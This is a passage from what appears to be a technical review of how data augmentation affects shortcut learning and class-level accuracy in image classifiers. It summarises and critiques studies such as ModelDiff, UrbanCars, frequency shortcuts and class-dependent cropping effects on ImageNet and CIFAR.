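| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

Noise augmentation raised the average by 6.5 points, but it lowered accuracy by nearly 10 points in fog and nearly 9 at low contrast.

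Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail. Most of a photograph's content is in the low frequencies, so random noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, damages fine detail most. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the broad areas. Because noise makes fine detail unreliable, a network trained on noisy images depends more on the broad areas, which helps with noise and many kinds of blur but makes fog more harmful.

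They tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time to the test images. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network was much more robust to high frequencies and somewhat less robust to the lowest. They also trained a network without noise augmentation on images filtered to remove fine detail. Its accuracy rose to 60.0% with frosted-glass blur and fell to 40.3% in fog, so removing fine detail was enough to produce much of the same pattern. It also lowered clean accuracy to 70.8%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) describes the same drop in clean accuracy for training methods that suppress high frequencies.

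These results make it harder to treat shape bias as a measure of robustness. Hermann and colleagues found that adding noise raised shape bias more than any other single augmentation, but in the results here, noise also harms performance in fog the most.

Training with low-frequency noise can make a network less accurate in fog, although the Fourier account suggests it should help. Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but not to fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies carry so much of a photograph's content that a network cannot easily learn to ignore them. The noise also matched fog only in its average strength, and did not reproduce the patches and loss of contrast in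 real haze.

AutoAugment avoided most of the trade-off. Its designers had chosen the transformations purely to raise clean accuracy, and Yin and colleagues removed those that change brightness or contrast so that the network would not train on the test corruptions. It still improved accuracy on clean images and on 11 of the 12 corruptions, all but zoom blur. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the transformations, because a network trained on many kinds of change cannot just switch from one range of frequencies to another. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) also concludes that mixing augmentations across low, middle and high frequencies improves overall robustness, while targeting a single corruption tends to reduce robustness to others.

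## Experiments that add a suspected cue and measure the response

Shape bias measures a preference between two broad kinds of cue, but researchers can also test a more specific cue, such as a spider's web or a watermark, by adding it to test images and leaving the rest of each image unchanged. If adding a web raises a network's average confidence in "spider" from 6% to 17%, the web's effect is 11 percentage points. Repeating the test on networks trained in different ways shows whether the training method changes how much they use the web.

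An added cue also covers part of the picture, which can change the output by itself. Comparing training methods partly corrects for this, because all the networks receive the same altered images. In some experiments, researchers add the cue only at test time, so any specific response to it must come from what the networks learned from ordinary photographs. In others, they also add the cue to the training images, as Shen and colleagues did with rows of random values, so they can choose how often it matches the label.

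### Finding cues with ModelDiff

Normally a researcher has to suspect a cue before testing it. Shah and colleagues designed ModelDiff to find candidate cues by comparing how two training methods use the same training images.

First, they train many networks with each method on random subsets of the training set. They then use linear regression to estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the network's score for the correct class on a given test image. For each test image and training method, this gives a vector with one number per training image. They rescale every vector to length 1.

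Second, they remove from the first method's list $\theta^{(1)}$ whatever it shares with the second method's list $\theta^{(2)}$:

$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \left(\theta^{(1)}\cdot\theta^{(2)}\right)\theta^{(2)}$$

Suppose there are only two training images, a spider on a leaf and a spider on a web. For some test image, the list is $(0.6, 0.8)$ with augmentation and $(1, 0)$ without it. The dot product of the two lists is 0.6, so the remainder is $(0.6, 0.8) - 0.6 \times (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$. The image with the web influences this prediction only in the networks trained with augmentation.

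Third, principal component analysis finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in these remainders across all test images. For each pattern, a person looks through the group of test images that fit it best and guesses what they have in common. In one group, every image showed a spider with a web in the background. Finally, the researchers check the guess by adding the suspected cue to test images and measuring the response.

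They tested two cues in each of three comparisons. The accuracy column and the last two columns list the more accurate training method first.

| Training methods compared | Accuracy | Added cue and class | Change in confidence, more accurate method | Change in confidence, less accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and random crops, or neither | 89%, 81% | Spider's web, "spider" | +15 points | +1 |
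| Flips and random crops, or neither | 89%, 81% | Yellow polka dots, "salamander" | +14 | +2 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet, or none | 89.1%, 63.9% | Yellow patch, "landbird" | −4 | +12 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet, or none | 89.1%, 63.9% | Human face, "landbird" | +4 | −1 |
| High learning rate and small batches, or the reverse | 93%, 89% | Window-like rectangles, "truck" | +2 | +7 |
| High learning rate and small batches, or the reverse | 93%, 89% | Black-and-white patch, "dog" | +9 | +14 |

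The more accurate method made networks respond more to the cue in three of the six cases and less in the other three. These experiments therefore don't support a general rule that more accurate training methods increase reliance on shortcuts, but they show that a large gain in accuracy can come with a stronger response to a particular spurious cue.

The first comparison used ResNet-18 networks and Living17, a set of animal photographs taken from ImageNet. Adding a web at 30% opacity raised confidence in "spider" by 11 points in networks trained with augmentation and by 1 point in those trained without it, and the difference grew as the web became more visible. Webs and polka dots are textures that remain visible after cropping, so the result fits the finding that random crops make networks rely more on texture than shape.

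Both cues came from groups that ModelDiff selected because they distinguish the augmented networks. ModelDiff also found patterns specific to the networks without augmentation, and some of those could be spurious cues that augmentation weakened. The experiment shows that augmentation strengthened these two cues, but it does not measure whether reliance on spurious cues increased overall.

The second comparison used Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Some networks first learned another task, ImageNet, before training on the birds. This pre-training removed the positive response to yellow that the other networks had apparently learned from yellow landbirds, but it introduced a response to human faces, which appear in the background of some landbird pictures. In the third comparison, on CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues changed the learning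 rate and the batch size together, so either could have caused the effect.

ModelDiff found similar patterns even among images on which both kinds of network gave the same answer. Comparing two networks' answers alone can therefore miss differences in the cues they use.

### Several shortcuts at once

An augmentation that weakens one shortcut may make the network rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with a data set called UrbanCars. The network has to distinguish "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as vans and trucks. They pasted each car onto a background like an alley or a forest road, and added a second object like a fire hydrant or a cow.

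In training, the background and the second object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images. Neither matches in 0.25%, which is only about 20 of the 8,000 training images reported in the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*.

The next table compares ordinary training of a ResNet-50 to training with each of four common augmentations. AugMix blends several altered copies of the same image. The first three numeric columns show how far accuracy falls when one or both cues no longer match the car, and the last shows accuracy on the usual mixture of images.

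| Training | Drop, unusual object | Drop, unusual background | Drop, both unusual | Accuracy, usual mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.2 points | 15.3 points | 69.2 points | 97.6% |
| Mixup | 9.3 | 12.6 | 61.8 | 98.3% |
| CutMix | 4.8 | 45.0 | 86.5 | 96.6% |
| Cutout | 10.4 | 15.8 | 71.4 | 97.8% |
| AugMix | 12.1 | 10.3 | 70.2 | 98.2% |

Mixup raised accuracy and made the network less dependent on both cues. CutMix lowered accuracy slightly. It more than halved the accuracy drop for unusual objects but nearly tripled the drop for unusual backgrounds. When both cues were misleading, the CutMix network classified only about 10% of the cars correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

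CutMix may strengthen the background cue because of how it assigns labels. A patch cut from the corner of an urban picture often contains only background, but it still adds to the "urban" share of the label. The network can therefore lower its loss by learning to identify backgrounds.

Li and colleagues also count Cutout and AugMix among the methods that strengthen a shortcut, but the evidence is weak. The test set has 500 images, so each single-cue drop is measured on about 125. The increases of 0.5 points for Cutout and 0.9 points for AugMix each correspond to roughly one image.

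ImageNet itself contains a shortcut. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. When researchers added a similar, transparent watermark to every validation image, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

All four augmentations reduced the drop in accuracy caused by the watermark, from 26.7 points for the standard network to 18.6 with mixup, 18.0 with Cutout, 16.8 with AugMix and 14.8 with CutMix. Accuracy on unmarked images stayed at 76.1% with mixup and rose with the other three, to 78.5% with CutMix. Although CutMix did best against watermarks, it was by far the worst of the four against backgrounds in UrbanCars. These ImageNet networks were trained separately, so other differences in their training recipes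 may have contributed to the results.

In a more controlled comparison, Li and colleagues started from one trained ResNet-50 and retrained only its last layer with each method. Every augmentation strengthened at least one shortcut, but most of the changes were small. Sensitivity to the background rose from 5.19 points to between 5.35 and 5.85. The gain in accuracy on cartons rose from 30 points to between 32 and 38. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a difference of two points is one image. Because only the last layer was retrained, this comparison doesn't measure what an augmentation does to the features in the rest of the network.

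The trade-off between shortcuts is much clearer when a method targets one of them. Group distributionally robust optimisation gives more training weight to whichever group of images the network handles worst. When Li and colleagues defined the groups by background alone, the accuracy drop for unusual backgrounds fell from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the drop for unusual second objects rose from 11.3 to 26.9. The second object still matched the car 95% of the time, so it remained a useful cue.

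The network's response to each cue also depends on the length of training. After one epoch of standard training, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the second object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. A method that identifies shortcuts early in training would therefore mostly detect the background and could miss the second object.

Li and colleagues' remedy trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image and combines the layers' outputs, weighted according to which alteration the image seems to have. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on the usual mixture. The method requires researchers to know which kinds of shortcut to expect.

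### Shortcuts made of frequencies

Some cues are hard to see and even harder to add to an image. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues removed cues instead, looking for shortcuts among the frequencies, or wave patterns, that make up an image. For each class, they deleted one frequency at a time from the test images and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They then kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most and deleted the rest from all test images.

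The remaining frequencies act as a shortcut if the network still recognises a high share of images from the class and now wrongly assigns a high share of images from other classes to it. The frequencies are then enough to produce the answer even when the object is something else.

The networks in the next table learned ten ImageNet classes. "Changed style" is a test set of drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ten related classes. In the last three columns, the first figure is the share still recognised and the second is the share wrongly assigned.

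| Network | Accuracy | Changed style | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.0% | 36.7% | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% | 80% / 4% |
| ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 86.2% | 42.3% | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% | 22% / 1% |
| ResNet-18, AugMix | 90.4% | 39.6% | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% | 34% / 3% |
| ResNet-18, stylised images | 91.6% | 48.7% | 6% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 98% / 55% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 37.4% | 16% / 5% | 70% / 23% | 42% / 4% |

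AutoAugment weakened all three shortcuts. AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the container ship shortcut. Training on stylised images nearly eliminated the zebra and container ship shortcuts but created a strong shortcut for Siamese cats, apparently based on shape. The larger ResNet-50 had a weaker zebra shortcut than ResNet-18 but a stronger container ship shortcut. It also had a new shortcut for airliners, with 54% recognised and 22% wrongly assigned.

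All three augmentations lowered accuracy on ordinary images here and raised it on images in changed styles. Wang and colleagues warn that such an improvement can come from a shortcut that happens to work on the new images. The network trained on stylised images recognised 49% of the tabby cats in changed styles, compared with 27% for the standard network, and its Siamese cat frequencies were enough to identify most of them.

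Their evidence from zebras is less convincing. They paired zebras with horses to test whether a network had learned the animal's shape as well as its stripes, and none of the five networks labelled more than 6% of the horses "zebra". But a network that had learned both would still have good reason to reject that label, because horses have no stripes.

The search method also missed some shortcuts because it tested frequencies one at a time. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, tested random combinations instead. Their method starts with large blocks of frequencies, keeps the combinations that give the lowest loss for a class, then searches within those combinations using smaller blocks. This reduced the estimated computing time for all of ImageNet from 354 days to about nine.

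On the ten-class task, the new method found strong shortcuts in six classes for the standard ResNet-18, up from two with the old method. For oxen, the share of images recognised from the selected frequencies rose from 2% to 90%. A low figure in the table above may therefore mean only that the old method missed a shortcut, which makes the comparison between augmentations less reliable.

In the 2025 experiments, two ResNets and two transformers trained on the full ImageNet all had frequency shortcuts. The networks were more accurate on classes with shortcuts than on other classes in several tests, including those on new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, corrupted images and images altered by the single-step FGSM attack. They were less accurate on classes with shortcuts when the images were cartoons, paintings and other renditions, probably because corruptions and small attacks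 preserve much of the texture, while renditions change it.

The transformer with the most shortcuts, a compact design called CCT, was also more robust to corruptions than ResNet-50. Both scored about 80% on ordinary images, but on corrupted images CCT scored 57.7% and ResNet-50 scored 48.9%. Relying on an easily learned texture can therefore be harmless or even useful, as long as the network also learns other features. The FGSM results are less convincing evidence of robustness because FGSM is a weak attack.

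The newer method also counts a class as having a shortcut if the network recognises enough of its filtered images, without checking how many filtered images from other classes the network assigns to it. ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary "window screen" photographs but 94% of the filtered ones. If the filter leaves a grid-like pattern in any picture, the network may label almost every filtered image "window screen", and the 94% would then be weak evidence of how it recognises real window screens. The study did not vary augmentation, so its results do not show how any heuristic affects these shortcuts.

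### Making a cue more or less reliable

Adding a cue to the training images lets researchers control how well it predicts the label. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) assigned a texture to each CIFAR-10 class and laid textures faintly over the images. They varied how often the texture matched the class, from 10% (chance) to 100%. At 75%, the texture provides about 1.7 of the 3.3 bits of information needed to identify one of ten classes.

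In one experiment, already trained networks were kept fixed and only a new classifier was trained on their output. The table gives averages over seven kinds of image representation, including raw pixels. "Same reliability" means the texture matches the class as often as in training. In the conflict test, the texture always belongs to another class.

| Texture matches class in training | Accuracy, same reliability | Accuracy, conflict | Answers that follow the texture, conflict |
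|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| 100%, degraded images | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |

As the texture became more reliable, accuracy rose on images like those in training and fell on conflicting images. Changing the data alone produced this trade-off, which critics of benchmark accuracy worry about. The order of the results was the same at four texture strengths.

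In the last row, degrading the training images did not make the classifiers robust, because the texture still predicted the class perfectly. An augmentation such as blur can therefore make images harder to classify without weakening a shortcut.

Park and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 from scratch. Average accuracy on conflicting images was 30.5% when the texture matched the class 10% of the time, and 8.8% when it matched 75% of the time. They then continued training on images with a highly reliable texture. After one epoch, accuracy on conflicting images fell from 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 epochs every network's predictions all matched the texture. An augmentation that makes a cue unreliable early in training may therefore have little lasting effect if the cue becomes reliable again later, for example during fine-tuning on new data.

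### Weight decay and normalisation

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* investigates whether networks can abandon a shortcut they have already learned. In this preprint, Truong and Truong (2026) argue that a network relying on a shortcut needs larger weights than one that spreads its decision over many real features. Weight decay would then slowly pull the network away from the shortcut. If $V_{\text{sc}}$ and $V_{\text{st}}$ are the sums of squared weights with the shortcut and with real features, and $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are the learning rate and weight decay, the time this takes should grow as

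$$T \propto \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{st}}}$$

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes one ten-thousandth of the total, so halving it takes about 6,900 steps. With a weight decay of 0.01, halving it takes ten times as long.

In one experiment, each CIFAR-10 class had its own border colour, which matched the image's class in 95% of the training images. Accuracy was then measured on images without borders. The next table gives the results for ResNet-18 with three levels of weight decay.

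| Normalisation | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| Batch | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

Accuracy was highest with moderate weight decay in both networks, and always higher with batch normalisation than with group normalisation. With group normalisation and a weight decay of 0.1, it was only 50.5%. Truong and Truong conclude that batch normalisation helps a network stop relying on the shortcut by strengthening the effect of weight decay on the channels that detect the border.

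This explanation is doubtful, because the rescaling in a batch-normalised layer cancels most of the direct effect of weight decay. Batch normalisation also raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 without a planted cue, so part of its 8.3-point advantage at a weight decay of 0.1 could be a general improvement. Training the same networks without borders would help separate the two effects. The comparison between normalisation methods also comes from a single run of each network.

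The theory requires the shortcut to need larger weights, but elsewhere the preprint assumes that it needs smaller ones, to explain why networks learn it first. The predicted relation between weight decay and delay also did not hold on CIFAR-10. In a six-layer network without normalisation, accuracy on borderless images was 58% to 69% with weak weight decay and 55% to 58% with moderate weight decay, the opposite of what the theory would suggest (though one caption puts the peak at moderate values).

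If batch normalisation does help networks stop using a coloured border, that could still be consistent with Benz and colleagues' finding that it makes them depend more on non-robust features. A border is large and visible, so an attacker limited to tiny changes could not easily alter it. A network that learned fine patterns in the object instead would depend less on the planted shortcut but might be easier to attack. Nobody seems to have measured both effects in the same networks.

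### How planted cues differ from natural ones

A coloured border is simpler than most natural cues because it appears in the same place in every image, has one colour per class and has nothing to do with the object. Truong and Truong also tried different amounts of weight decay on two datasets with more natural cues, and moderate weight decay did not help on either. On Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are real scenes, accuracy on the worst group stayed between 7% and 9% throughout. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which they treated blond hair as the spurious cue for smiling, more weight decay slightly lowered worst-group accuracy, from 89.1% to 87.0%.

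The ImageNet watermark is a cue for more than one class. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, inserted random strings of seven characters into 998 ImageNet photographs and tested 20 pre-trained networks. They measured how well each class score separated images with text from the same images without it. Chinese characters affected the scores for "carton" but also for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to them.

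This helps explain why the watermark used by Li and colleagues lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points but raised its average probability for "carton" by only 7.6 points. Many of the wrong answers must therefore have gone to other classes. Simply covering the middle of the picture may also have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

When Bykov and colleagues used Latin letters instead of Chinese characters, they found the strongest responses in classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable thing to look for. The spider's web is a similar case. It is also closer to a natural cue than a coloured border, because the networks learned it from ordinary photographs. But the training set contains nothing like a web spread evenly over a whole picture of another animal.

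Tests of this kind cover only the cues that researchers think of or that a search method finds. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a network can pass a test for known shortcuts without using meaningful features, because it may have switched to an unidentified shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that there is still no theory of when weakening one shortcut strengthens another, and that real data contain several shortcuts, only some of which are covered by any set of image edits.

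## Breakdowns by class and subgroup: who loses when the average rises

Splitting test accuracy by class can reveal losses that don't show up in the average, and it doesn't require guessing which cue matters. Suppose a test set has ten equally large classes, and a training heuristic raises accuracy by 2 points in nine of them and lowers it by 8 points in the tenth. The average rises by $(9 \times 2 - 8)/10 = 1$ point, so an engineer who checks only the average will keep the heuristic.

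### Crop strength and class accuracy

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, looked for ImageNet classes that lose accuracy when the average rises. They trained ResNet-50 networks with mirror flips and random crops, and varied the minimum crop size from 100% of the image (no cropping) to the usual 8%. Each result is an average over 20 networks. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

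Each of these losses is 11 of the class's 50 validation images, and these are extreme cases among 1,000 classes. A statistical test at the 99% level ruled out a benefit from cropping for 2.6% of the classes. Chance alone could produce that result in at most about 1% of classes, so some of the losses are real, but they affect a small minority of classes.

The losses can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a new linear classifier on iNaturalist, which has 10,000 classes of plants, animals and other organisms. Accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet training included random crops.

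They attribute the losses to crops that change the correct label. Let $x$ be an image with training label $y$, let $T(x)$ be a random crop of it, and let $f^*$ give the correct label for any image. If a crop no longer shows the object, $f^*(T(x))$ differs from $y$. A network with zero training error still outputs $y$ for that crop, so it cannot match $f^*$. This proof applies to the crops and does not predict which classes will lose accuracy on whole photographs.

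Balestriero and colleagues tested six pre-trained networks on crops of various sizes. On average, accuracy began to fall when a crop kept less than 30% of the image. For some classes, 8% of the image was enough to maintain accuracy, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. The same classes were sensitive in all six networks, and blanking out squares or changing colours produced similar differences between classes. A single crop setting therefore leaves some classes with many fewer informative training images than others.

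This explanation cannot account for every case, because weight decay also had uneven effects and does not alter the images. At the 99% level, the test ruled out a benefit from weight decay for 15.3% of classes in ResNet-50 and 63.9% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. With so many classes failing to benefit, average accuracy in ConvNeXt-Tiny may not have risen, so this may not be a loss hidden by a rising average.

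Choosing the best crop setting separately for each class would give an average accuracy of 79.37%, compared with 77.14% for the standard setting. That figure is optimistic because each class's best result was chosen after the fact, and no single network achieved it. When Balestriero and colleagues trained networks with random crops only for the classes that benefit, the other classes lost accuracy just as fast as before.

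### How much of the loss comes from the labels

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, including Balestriero, replied to this study in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (2023). They suspected that many of the lost answers were not real mistakes, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, even when the photograph shows several objects or fits two class names equally well. They therefore also scored the networks with ReaL, a 2020 relabelling of the validation images in which people checked suggested labels and could accept more than one per image.

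They trained ten ResNet-50 networks at each of ten crop settings. For each class, they subtracted the accuracy with standard crops from the highest accuracy at any setting. This difference cannot be negative, so it slightly exaggerates small losses.

On the 50 classes with the largest losses, accuracy fell by 5 points with the original labels but only 1 point with the ReaL labels. With the ReaL labels, 37 classes lost more than 4 points, down from 83 with the original labels, and none lost more than 11. For barn spiders, accuracy on the original labels fell from 63% to 47% as cropping became stronger, but accuracy on the ReaL labels was highest with the strongest crops.

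The drop from 5 points to 1 probably overstates the effect of better labels, because Kirichenko and colleagues picked those 50 classes for their losses on the original labels. Classes picked for an extreme result on one measure tend to look less extreme on another. The counts of 83 and 37 avoid this problem because they cover all 1,000 classes and use the same threshold for both sets of labels. They show that better labels reduce the number of classes with larger losses by a little over half.

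### Which classes the networks confuse

Kirichenko and colleagues then examined the wrong answers that became more common with strong cropping. They left out animals, whose ImageNet labels are especially unreliable. The table gives some of these confusions. The rise is relative to the crop setting at which the confusion was rarest. The overlap is the share of images with at least one of the two ReaL labels that have both.

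| Correct class | Wrong answer | Rise | Overlap | Type of confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic gown | Mortarboard | 18.4 points | 50% | Objects that appear together |
| Sunglass | Sunglasses | 13.0 | 81% | Ambiguous names |
| Mailbag | Purse | 12.8 | 6% | Similar objects |
| Assault rifle | Military uniform | 8.4 | 24% | Objects that appear together |
| Bath towel | Pillow | 4.4 | 0% | Unrelated objects |
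| Muzzle | Sandal | 3.2 | 0% | Unrelated objects |

About 53% of the confusions were between similar objects, 21% between objects that appear together, 16% between classes with ambiguous names and 10% between unrelated objects. With extra labels, "sunglasses" can count as a correct answer for "sunglass", but "purse" can't for "mailbag". The unrelated confusions are the most worrying, though each is based on very few images. A rise of 3.2 points, for example, is fewer than two photographs out of 50.

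Their explanation is that cropping makes the training images of two classes overlap. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". The network then learns to classify close-ups of wheels as "car", and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) cites the same explanation and describes confusion between similar or co-occurring classes as a drawback of strong augmentation.

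One of the paper's examples would cause the opposite error to the one it reports. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a crop of an image labelled "academic gown" may show only the mortarboard, which should make networks predict "academic gown" too often. But they found that networks increasingly classify photographs of gowns as "mortarboard". Crops that show only the gown in images labelled "mortarboard" would explain this better.

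Class size may matter too. In ImageNet, 104 classes have fewer than the usual 1,300 training images, and average accuracy on them fell by 0.6 points with stronger cropping. When two classes overlap, a network can lower its loss by favouring the larger one.

### Changing the crops for a few classes

If the overlap explanation is right, helping "wheel" requires milder crops for "car". Kirichenko and colleagues therefore looked for classes that networks wrongly predicted much more often under strong cropping. For each of these classes, they chose the crop strength that minimised the number of images missed plus the number wrongly assigned to the class. They kept the standard crops for all other classes.

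| Crops in training | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (at least 8% of the image) | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild (at least 60%) | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No random crops for classes that lose accuracy | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted for 10 classes | 76.70% | 54.99% | 77.84% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

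The first two rows show the pattern from the ten-class example in real data. Going from mild to standard crops raises average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowers accuracy on the 50 affected classes by 5.2 points. Adjusting the crops for 50 classes recovers nearly half of that loss and lowers average accuracy by 0.1 points.

The third row shows the result of the earlier remedy from Balestriero and colleagues, which lowers accuracy on the affected classes by another 11 points. Overlap between classes explains this fairly well. If "wheel" images are no longer randomly cropped but "car" images still are, even more of the close-ups of wheels in training carry the label "car".

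The success of the adjusted crops is good evidence for the explanation, although Kirichenko and colleagues chose the classes and crop strengths using the same validation images on which they report the results. The gain also appears with ReaL labels, where adjusting the crops for 30 classes raised accuracy from 70.66% to 72.28% on the 50 classes whose ReaL accuracy had fallen most. However, training an already fully trained network for five more epochs with adjusted crops slightly lowered accuracy on the affected classes.

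### Other augmentations, data sets and architectures

Augmentations other than cropping also affect classes unevenly. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ViT-S, a small vision transformer, with increasing strengths of RandAugment, which applies random colour changes, shifts and distortions. Average accuracy rose by about 0.5 points, while a minority of classes lost about 4 points. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of tiny images in 100 classes, mixup raised average accuracy from 78.11% to 78.53% but increased confusion between related classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to image-mixing methods more generally.

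Newer architectures seem less affected by cropping, but the evidence is mixed. Balestriero and colleagues found that cropping clearly failed to help 2.6% of classes in ResNet-50, 0.7% in a vision transformer and none in ConvNeXt-Tiny. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that ViT-S lost accuracy on largely the same classes as ResNet-50. Adjusting the crops for only ten classes raised ViT-S's accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

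Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, repeated the cropping experiment on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, averaging four runs at each crop strength. On Fashion-MNIST, a ResNet-50's accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when the crops removed 36% of the image's width and height. Its accuracy on coats started to fall from 86% when the crops removed only 10%, and was close to zero when they removed 43%.

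EfficientNetV2S, another convolutional network, behaved much like ResNet-50. In a Swin transformer, which processes an image as small patches, the steep fall for coats began at 30% instead of 23%, and for dresses at 47% instead of 40%. The transformer's best accuracy was slightly lower than ResNet-50's.

These figures look much worse than the ImageNet results, but the procedure differs. Angelakis and Rass cropped every training image by the same proportion, whereas the usual recipe mixes small crops with nearly whole images. At 43%, the network trains only on enlarged pieces that cover about a third of the picture, and is then tested on whole coats. Heavy cropping also lowers average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average peaked at 76.4% with crops that removed 10% and fell to about 21% at 70%, so an engineer watching it would notice the problem and choose milder crops. The experiments confirm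 that classes tolerate different amounts of cropping, but they are weaker evidence that a rising average hides large losses.

*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures the gap between the highest and lowest class accuracy, and reports that its training method limits how much augmentation widens this gap on five data sets. The gap can widen even when no class loses accuracy, if the best class improves more than the worst.

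### Background colour within a class

Accuracy can also vary within a class. Chiu, Chen and Ma (2023), in *Better May Not Be Fairer*, sorted the 20,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by background colour, using seven colours and a group for everything else. For each class, they measured how much accuracy varied between the groups:

$$\sigma_w=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-\bar{s})^2}{\sum_i w_i-1}}$$

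Here $s_i$ is the accuracy on group $i$, $w_i$ is the number of images in it, and $\bar{s}$ is the class's overall accuracy. If a network correctly classifies 96% of 900 images with ordinary backgrounds and 87% of 100 images with unusual ones, the spread is 2.7 percentage points. The combined figure for all classes is the square root of the average squared spread.

The next table gives their results for a ResNet-18, with accuracy taken from the best epoch.

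| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 spread | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.16% | 2.24 points | 78.52% | 12.24 points |
| Mixup | 95.96% | 2.17 | 77.91% | 11.94 |
| Cutout | 95.94% | 1.91 | 78.21% | 12.45 |
| CutMix | 96.17% | 1.91 | 78.87% | 12.62 |
| AutoAugment | 95.82% | 2.11 | 78.57% | 11.74 |

On CIFAR-10, all four augmentations raised accuracy and slightly reduced its spread across backgrounds. On CIFAR-100, CutMix raised both accuracy and the spread, AutoAugment raised accuracy and reduced the spread, and the other two lowered accuracy. These results do not support a general trade-off between average accuracy and evenness across backgrounds. Chiu and colleagues emphasise that large gaps remained after augmentation and after pre-training on ImageNet, and they take the gaps as a sign that networks rely on background colour.

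Much of the spread could be chance, however. An earlier version of the paper, *Better May Not Be Fairer* (2022), lists the group sizes, and many are tiny. CIFAR-10 has only two test images of trucks on red backgrounds, so a single error there gives an accuracy of 50%. Even if background had no effect, a class with $N$ test images in $G$ groups and an accuracy of $p$ would have a spread of roughly

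$$\sqrt{\frac{(G-1)\,p\,(1-p)}{N-1}}$$

With eight groups and the standard network's accuracy, the expected spread is about 1.8 points for CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class, and about 11 points for CIFAR-100, which has 100. The measured spreads of 2.24 and 12.24 points are only a little higher. The expected spread also shrinks as accuracy rises, so part of the improvement on CIFAR-10 would occur even if the augmentations didn't change how the network uses backgrounds.

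Chiu and colleagues also propose an augmentation, FlowAug, which uses a generative model to change an image's overall style while keeping its content. One version reached 96.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a spread of 1.65 points, about what chance alone would produce at that accuracy.

### From a class loss to a cue

Even a reliable difference in accuracy between backgrounds does not prove that the network uses the background, because aeroplanes photographed against black may also be darker, smaller or seen from unusual angles. UrbanCars avoids this problem because its backgrounds are pasted in, so researchers can change the scene and keep the same car.

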